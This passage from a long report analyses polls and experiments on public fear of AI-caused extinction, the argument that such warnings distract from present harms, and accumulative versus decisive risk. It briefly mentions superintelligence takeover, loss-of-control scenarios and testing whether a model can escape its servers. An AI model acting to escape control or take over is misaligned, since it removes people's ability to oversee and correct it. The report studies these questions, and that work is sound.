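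The fear looks smaller still when compared with fears of other dangers. In April 2023, YouGov found nearly half of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. In another American survey that year, people chose the most likely cause from a short list, and only about 4% chose AI. A British survey asked people to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. About 9% named AI and a similar share named natural disasters, while 42% named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

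Offering a middle option can also change the result. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53% expected more harm. A survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both. About half chose that answer, and 39% said it does more harm.

The largest wording effect appears in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, described in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Many of the 63% apparently wanted some kind of rule and chose the only one offered.

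These effects don't make polling useless. YouGov tested three ways of asking about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% with no background, 61% with an argument in favour, and 60% with arguments on both sides. Similar questions from different organisations can also produce very similar answers. In a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*), 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next decade and 42% a negative one. When the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 about AI's effect on society, the figures were 16% and 40%, according to AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026).

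### Polls that advocates pay for

Groups that want stricter rules commission many of the polls on AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, found that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the POLITICO poll, only 48% wanted a pause, but respondents could also choose to continue development for the sake of its benefits, and 31% did. The difference may be due to the sponsor, the attractive alternative to a pause, or both.

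Quinnipiac, an independent pollster, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for oversight, found less support, between 59% and 78%, when it asked about federal oversight in eight ways. It also published the full wording of its questions, so anyone can check them.

Some of that wording is questionable. In one item, 84% of voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addresses it. Agreeing is the easiest answer to give, and because the item combines two claims, a voter who accepted the first but distrusted Congress had no good way to answer.

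A question about a specific bill can be just as hard to interpret. In a poll released on 9 September, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill by Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The bill would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence, and some supporters may have wanted only the pause. The polling firm, Data for Progress, also works for progressive causes. The result came out the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can't explain much of the support.

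### Which AI risks come first?

When pollsters ask about several dangers, misuse and everyday harms usually rank above extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov poll about the effects of technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned about a technology ending the human race, though that is still a large minority. Extinction also came last in the Seismic Foundation's research.

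People rate loss of control as a greater concern when the question doesn't mention extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, keeping AI under human control was as important to people as protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal as important, but only about half gave a high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Some people may have taken "human control" to mean preventing a rogue superintelligence, and others to mean having someone to appeal to when a bank's computer turns down a loan.

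In Britain, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported in late 2023 that 18% of people thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs and society. YouGov later had an AI system interview British residents and sort what they said into topics. Of those interviewed, 32% mentioned misuse and online harms, such as scams and deepfakes. These answers are closer to unprompted than answers chosen from a list of risks, although the interviewer's follow-up questions could have steered people.

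Worry about jobs has grown quickly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. Fewer people feared for their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that jobs were his main concern about AI because he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

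Headlines about rankings need checking too. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI than other threats*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports a poll that compared AI's environmental impact with that of other industries that emit a lot of greenhouse gas. A reader could wrongly take the title to mean that more people fear AI's energy use than its other dangers. The poll found 72% at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, almost the same as Quinnipiac's figure for concern about human survival.

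### Where AI ranks among other problems

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, so it measures both what people mention unprompted and what they consider most important. In February 2026, 29% named the government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026).

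The September warnings did not make AI the public's top concern. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported in October that inflation, the leading issue for four years, had become more important than ever. At the end of the month, voters' top priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported the day before the vote that the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in another AP-NORC survey.

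Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries asked people about a fixed list of 16 problems, including healthcare, which 61% worried about a great deal. AI wasn't on the list. SmarterArticles finds that telling, but AI's absence shows only what the pollsters thought worth asking about.

Jain's poll is more useful because the same people answered questions about both extinction and priorities. It found that 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause extinction, and that 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and gave AI priority. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27) gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who expected extinction seem little more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. About two-thirds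 of the voters who gave AI priority didn't expect extinction, and may have cared about jobs, data centres or even promoting AI.

### Do people act on their fears?

SmarterArticles argues that people who really believed AI would probably destroy humanity would do something about it. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 that the campaign group PauseAI called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. But turnout in London in February doesn't show how Americans would respond to the warnings in September, and most people never join protests about the issues they care about.

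Chatbot use is no better as a test. According to AInauten's summary of Pew's survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August, 48% of people who used AI every day said it worried them. They aren't necessarily hypocrites, because one person who gives up a chatbot has almost no effect on whether companies build superintelligence, and may fall behind at work. People who worry about climate change still drive, for similar reasons.

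People do act against data centres. In the poll reported by EconoTimes, 72% opposed having one in their community, and local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of projects. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to voters' fears about them, according to Common Dreams. Opponents of a data centre can attend a planning meeting or phone an official, while people worried about the risk of extinction have no equivalent meeting or official.

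The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that some of this opposition is about AI itself. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban it. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the data centre came with rules covering safety, extreme risks and job protection. If people had objected only to noise and electricity prices, those rules should have made little difference, though any set of safeguards may make a project sound more acceptable.

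### Weak belief or powerlessness?

People who feel powerless may see no point in making AI a priority, and polls show that many doubt the institutions that would have to act. In May 2026, 67% told CBS News (2026) that the government probably or certainly wouldn't ensure the proper use of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A voter who cares about AI but sees no difference between the parties has to choose a candidate on some other issue. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

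However, distrust of politicians doesn't usually stop people from naming a problem. Government and political leadership topped Gallup's list in February. Inflation and the war with Iran also ranked high, though both are largely beyond a voter's control. Powerlessness is therefore a poor explanation for why people don't mention AI when a pollster asks what matters, though it might explain why they don't protest.

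Other evidence suggests that the belief itself is often weak. In a 2023 American survey, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. People who felt terrified but helpless would report much more worry than that. The large effects of question wording also suggest that many people have no settled estimate of the danger and form one when asked. Expectations about timing matter too. In the same survey, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, compared with 22% within 50 years. People can easily give a threat that seems decades away less attention than immediate concerns such as rent.

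A weak or distant belief is therefore the more likely explanation for most people, and powerlessness adds to it. The 2023 figures predate the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, so daily worry may have grown since. A pollster could test both explanations by asking people who expect extinction how often they think about it, and whether they would make AI a priority if they thought their vote could reduce the risk.

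### Did the September alarm change opinion?

To find out whether Coxon's resignation and the reaction to it changed people's minds, researchers need polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after, but there are few of these. SmarterArticles says that belief in the danger "rose on cue", citing 53% in Yahoo's October 2025 poll and 63% in POLITICO's September 2026 poll. But Yahoo asked how likely destruction was, while POLITICO's figure includes people who saw only a moderate risk. Without them, POLITICO's figure is 37%, and the same comparison would show a steep fall.

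Quinnipiac's question about harm and good is a better test because its wording stayed the same. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%. At the end of September it was 53%. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about four points by chance, so opinion on this question was essentially flat between March and September. Most of the rise came before the alarm. However, the question is about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

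YouGov has repeatedly asked about human extinction from AI since 2023. In April of that year, 46% of 20,810 Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI …*, 2023). That November, the figure was 43% of 1,989 people. A year later it was 36% of 1,110 people, according to MarketingProfs. That last drop is larger than chance would normally produce, and it happened while AI models were improving quickly. Concern began to rise again in 2025 (YouGov, 2025), well over a year before Coxon resigned.

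By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, the figure had barely moved, from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals covers three years, so the September warnings can account for only the last part of it.

Polls about the speed of AI development don't show a jump either. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was lower, at 64%, but the polls used different samples and methods, so the difference doesn't prove that people had calmed down. The May poll shows that most Americans already wanted slower development before the post.

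The public showed some signs of reacting in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out the same month, after the series of warnings. The warnings probably increased concern about AI's dangers, at least for a while, but they had much less effect on people's overall opinion of AI or on their political priorities.

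Earlier publicity also had little effect in Britain. When the government hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, front pages carried warnings about the end of humanity. The share of Britons whose first thought about AI was human survival was essentially the same as in an earlier YouGov poll.

### Parties and age groups

How far Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI depends on whether the question is about fear or policy.

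| Question (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI (AI Policy Institute, June) | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| AI needs strict regulation (Rutgers University, August) | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| Support a pause and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, September) | 72% | 63% | 9 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune, September) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
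| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

Republicans are much less likely to call the risks very serious, but most of them still want rules. People can support rules without being very afraid, just as they want fire exits in buildings they don't expect to burn down.

Republicans have also overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence hardly changed, at 46%, so the total doesn't show the reversal. The reversal happened before President Trump dismissed the warnings in September, though he had already championed the industry for more than a year. It could happen again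 in the other direction if a Democrat becomes president.

Poll results conflict on whether young people worry more about AI than older people do. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But in a Bentley-Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly half of adults aged 18 to 29 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. In Pew's February survey, 48% of people under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively, although 66% of them used chatbots.

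The age bands may explain part of the conflict. When Research!America (2026) asked people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks, 60% of those aged 18 to 24 chose the risks, compared with 37% of those aged 25 to 34. A poll that groups everyone from 18 to 34 would average out this difference. The groups may differ because people in their early twenties are looking for their first jobs, while those a few years older may already use AI in established careers. All of this is speculative, since each age band contains relatively few respondents and the AI Policy Institute's online volunteers may not be typical of young people.

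### Other countries

Americans are among the more pessimistic publics about AI. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% said AI's current impact on society is negative, 10% said it is positive, and most of the rest said it is mixed. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos' 32-country survey, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

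However, people can be both excited about AI and afraid of it. Somebody in a fast-growing economy may expect AI to bring better medicine and schools while fearing that it will take their job. National levels of nervousness also don't show what people are nervous about. In the Ipsos results, a German who worries about privacy would look the same as an American who worries about extinction. People in different countries also use survey scales differently, and some are more inclined to answer almost any question positively.

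*What does the public think about AI?*, GovAI's review of public opinion research, warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world. The September 2026 polls about human survival came mostly from the US, so the claim that "most people" fear extinction from AI is well supported only for Americans answering particular questions.

Priorities look more alike across countries. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name the most important problem facing their country. The economy, work, governance and safety ranked highest. An AI worry connected to one of these, such as losing a job or falling for a scam, is more likely to be among people's top concerns than one that isn't.

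## Do warnings of extinction change minds or crowd out other concerns?

The warnings of September 2026 barely changed which problems voters wanted politicians to solve first. Critics think the warnings still did damage, because talk of extinction may draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. This distraction argument combines claims about public opinion, politics and money. Researchers have properly tested only the first, and their results mostly contradict it.

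### The distraction argument

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept six days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Natasha Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Her argument doesn't depend on whether executives believe their own warnings, but she found the timing suspicious because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Coxon's resignation explains the timing more simply, although the executives may still have welcomed the change of subject.

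Other critics made similar complaints that autumn. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called extinction a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru said company leaders present their products as superintelligent instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they also lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Gary Marcus thinks AI poses many real risks, and that constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

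The argument goes back at least to the first wave of extinction warnings in 2023. That June, a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought such talk encouraged countries to race one another and let a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, called for research and policy focused on stopping people from using AI to hurt others.

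Some people on the left reject the argument. The day after Seymour's article appeared, the same magazine, Jacobin, published Leigh Phillips's reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Many of Phillips's allies dismiss the warnings as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of AI and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips thinks the dangers are real and wants unions and governments to confront them together.

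People who say that extinction warnings "distract" could mean that hearing them makes the public worry less about fraud or bias. They could also mean that the warnings take up journalists' and lawmakers' limited time, or that funders pay for research on superintelligence instead of discrimination. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might fear deepfakes as much as ever while their parliament spends its only AI debate of the year on rogue AI.

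### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best test of the claim about public worry comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

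Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, all about existential threats for one group, present harms such as discrimination and misinformation for another, and AI's benefits for the third. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

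Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The last column accounts for the researchers having tested 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

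| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
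| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, when they should have fallen if the distraction argument were right, though most of those increases were small enough to be due to chance. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

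The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which very nearly passed the corrected test. In the third experiment, the same question produced a small rise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that rise, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among the people in that sample. But the third experiment didn't exactly repeat the second, in which half of the participants were British and each participant rated only one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The finding that extinction talk doesn't reduce concern about present harms is therefore firmer for Americans than for Britons.

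The impact ratings seem crude, because participants rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of present harms such as biased software or lost jobs. They probably gave high scores to anything that sounded serious, and a scale used that way could miss real changes in opinion.

The experiments also left out much of what critics worry about. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas the public has heard these warnings for years. Their ratings come closer to measuring what people agree with when asked than what they prioritize. Nobody in the extinction group had to give up a story about present harms to read about extinction, but in a newspaper one story can displace another from the front page.

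Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, overstates the result by treating it as proof that the whole distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments tested only the part about public opinion. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, counts them as evidence against distraction in individual people, but leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding and regulation. The review cites no replication by another team.

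### An evening at Harvard

Other studies have measured whether people become more afraid of AI after hearing about its dangers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, so Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. They published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

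About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band before Soares spoke, and it rose to the 60–80% band afterwards. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because the median can jump a whole band when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered theirs.

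Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their estimates, so chance would explain this pattern just as well.

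This audience was unusual even before the talk, when 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Only 4 of the 89 people in the matched sample were undergraduates, so the results don't represent the opinion of Harvard students.

The 50% and 70% figures also can't be compared with the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey of researchers. Kestin and Soares adapted that survey's question, but they told their audience to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded", which rules out government intervention. Someone who expects strict regulation could answer 70% to their question and 5% to the original.

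Even the modest rise in the mean may overstate how far people changed their minds. No comparison group attended a different talk, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted a week. The survey also had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether people who grew more worried about extinction grew less worried about anything else.

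### Reading about a social network for AI

A warning may make people think of extinction without mentioning it. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* describes an online experiment with 170 Americans, run shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. Some participants read a short article about this kind of network, and others read about uses of AI that centre on people. The first group saw AI as more of an existential threat and felt more anxious about it. Heavy users of AI accounted for most of the difference.

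This experiment is small. If the groups were equal in size, each had 85 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. Splitting the sample again into heavy and light users makes each group smaller still, so the finding about heavy users needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Some of the gap between the groups may also come from the comparison article, because reading about helpful, human-centred AI could have calmed the group that read it. In that case, the network alarmed the other group less than the gap suggests.

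At Harvard, the people who knew most about the subject changed their views least, whereas in this experiment heavy AI users reacted most. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing the arguments about superintelligence, and vice versa.

### Why alarm may not lead to action

People can raise their estimate of a danger without doing anything about it. In a message test with 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

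They also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the well-publicised open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. If those stories caused the rise, a present harm did more to raise public interest in regulation than years of warnings about extinction.

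This also weakens the distraction argument, since a message that hardly moves people is unlikely to make them stop worrying about their jobs. But the test took place about a year before Coxon's post and the incidents of summer 2026, and the message may have been weak partly because the danger still seemed remote. The researchers also already wanted campaigners to talk about everyday harms, and the results support that strategy.

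### News, laws and money

There has been no comparable test of the claim that talk of extinction diverts the news media and lawmakers from other concerns. In the 27-country news study, existential risk appeared in only 7.2% of the articles that reported a harm or risk, so it can't have displaced much coverage of present harms. However, that study ended long before the warnings of September 2026.

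A better test would use a sudden event. Researchers could count articles about fraud, bias and surveillance in the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation, and compare the change with that over the same weeks in other years. They could do the same with parliamentary questions and committee hearings. If the number of hearings on AI stayed the same and more of them dealt with extinction, other topics must have received less time.

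The evidence about governments is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Official attention narrowed at the summit, as it did in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a summit or report with a limited scope doesn't stop other officials from working on everything else. The review of anthropomorphism cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

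Laws have dealt with both kinds of risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although he signed it only months after the first wave of extinction warnings. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

The available figures show no collapse in funding for the AI ethics community. In 2021, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's research institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

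These grants don't show whether funders would have given even more without the warnings. They are also weak evidence about universities or government research budgets, where a shift would be harder to spot. To find out whether AI safety took money from AI ethics, researchers would need to know what each funder would otherwise have paid for. A donor from the effective altruism movement who stopped funding AI safety might well go back to buying malaria nets rather than give the money to AI ethics.

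### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction argument into a formal one so that they could examine each step. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
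2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.

If the premises are true, existential risk talk distracts from present harms, so anyone who disputes that conclusion has to reject at least one premise. For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

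| Supposed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues | Problem with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom | Extinction talk could have added to it |
| Executives dominate policy debates | They already had money and power, as tobacco and energy executives did | Powerful people may still use extinction talk to keep their influence |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Google publicly apologised for a present problem, biased images; OpenAI allegedly stopped staff from raising safety concerns with regulators | These are two examples from 2024; in September 2026 company leaders did warn about the future |
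| Politicians focus on future AI | Biden and Newsom acted on present harms | A few examples can't show what other lawmakers neglected |

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because attention isn't always fixed. Someone who reads about rogue AI may become curious about AI in general and go on to read about biased hiring software. They also argue that extinction talk strengthens the case for regulating companies now, but they accept that it could cause some distraction. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might pay to remove biased material from training data, which some people worried about superintelligence would consider useless.

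They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". That is a fair verdict on the evidence critics have offered, but a lack of evidence for distraction in politics isn't evidence that it doesn't happen. The two premises in their version also leave out critics' claims about public worry and research grants. Lennard's version would survive most of their objections too, because it requires only that extinction talk gives executives something more comfortable to discuss than data centres, not that it made them powerful.

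Much of the dispute comes from disagreement about the risks themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million will consider an hour of hearings on it wasted, while someone who puts it at 10% will think an hour is far too little, even if the committee has to postpone its work on deepfakes. Better data on hearings and headlines wouldn't do much to resolve their disagreement.

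### Small harms that add up

People who make the distraction argument assume that present harms and existential risks are separate problems. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments seem to have thought so too, because their ratings of the two formed distinct clusters. Geoffrey Hinton also distinguished between them, telling CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious".

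Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges this division. She uses "decisive" risk for the usual picture, in which a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's future. Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. These disruptions include familiar problems such as manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and job losses, which are dangerous because each can make the others worse.

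Suppose, for example, that a society can survive a shock of up to 100 units, and that AI-related harms lower that limit by 4 units a year. After 13 years the limit is 48. A financial crisis of 50 units, which the society would once have survived easily, would now make it collapse, and historians might blame the crisis alone. But if new laws and institutions restored 4 units a year, the damage would never build up.

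The accumulative view therefore holds only if AI harms societies faster than they recover and the final collapse is permanent. The second condition is demanding, since many societies have rebuilt after wars, plagues and depressions. Kasirzadeh describes a possible route to catastrophe but doesn't estimate how likely it is. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argues only that present AI harms could make other existential risks worse, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

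Philosophers have begun to use the distinction between gradual and sudden catastrophe in other debates. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that one model of how humanity might survive AI would need to be more complicated to allow for gradual routes to disaster. The distinction also matters for surveys. AI Impacts used the phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment", which could describe a slow collapse as well as a sudden takeover, so some of the researchers whose answers produced the 5% median may have had a slow collapse in mind.

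If Kasirzadeh is right, people who want to prevent human extinction have a reason to care about fraud and surveillance, and people who campaign against those harms may be reducing existential risk without intending to. The two groups would still compete for some of the same money. Auditing a bank's lending software and testing whether a model can escape from its servers require different experts, so a funder with one grant has to choose between them.

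The accumulative view also gives critics a more specific version of the distraction argument. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) worry that vivid catastrophes lead safety researchers to overlook harms that build up through everyday use, a mistake they call "trajectory neglect". They imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether an argument with a friend proves that people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply looks harmless, but over months the replies might leave the person more suspicious and isolated.

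Such harms are hard to study because no single answer is clearly wrong, and because an isolated person may have been isolated before turning to the chatbot for company. Li and colleagues don't measure how much safety researchers neglect these harms, and they don't claim that the harms matter more than extinction. They recommend following users over time, because a test that checks one reply at a time would pass every message in the imagined conversation.

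## How can a reader judge how widely shared a concern is, and whether that bears on its truth?

Both sides of the dispute over extinction warnings cite poll results, signatures and view counts. A reader can work out what these numbers show in five steps: stating the claim exactly, finding comparable survey figures, checking who supports the claim, counting the independent sources, and seeing whether organisations that have to satisfy people who disagree have accepted it. These steps give an estimate of how widely a concern is shared, but finding out whether it is correct takes other evidence.

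### Step 1: State the claim exactly

A claim about AI risk is exact enough to check if it specifies what will happen, what will cause it, by when, and how likely it is. "Experts fear an AI catastrophe" leaves out almost all of this.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts saw a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. The median expert on the LEAP forecasting panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% or less. But the Delphi study counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. LEAP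 asked about the death of more than 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk of extinction.

"Loss of control" needs the same care. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Extinction is only the most severe outcome they consider, so someone can expect loss of control without expecting everyone to die. Their definition also excludes everyday failures in which a chatbot does something its developer didn't intend, but a person answering a poll might well count those.

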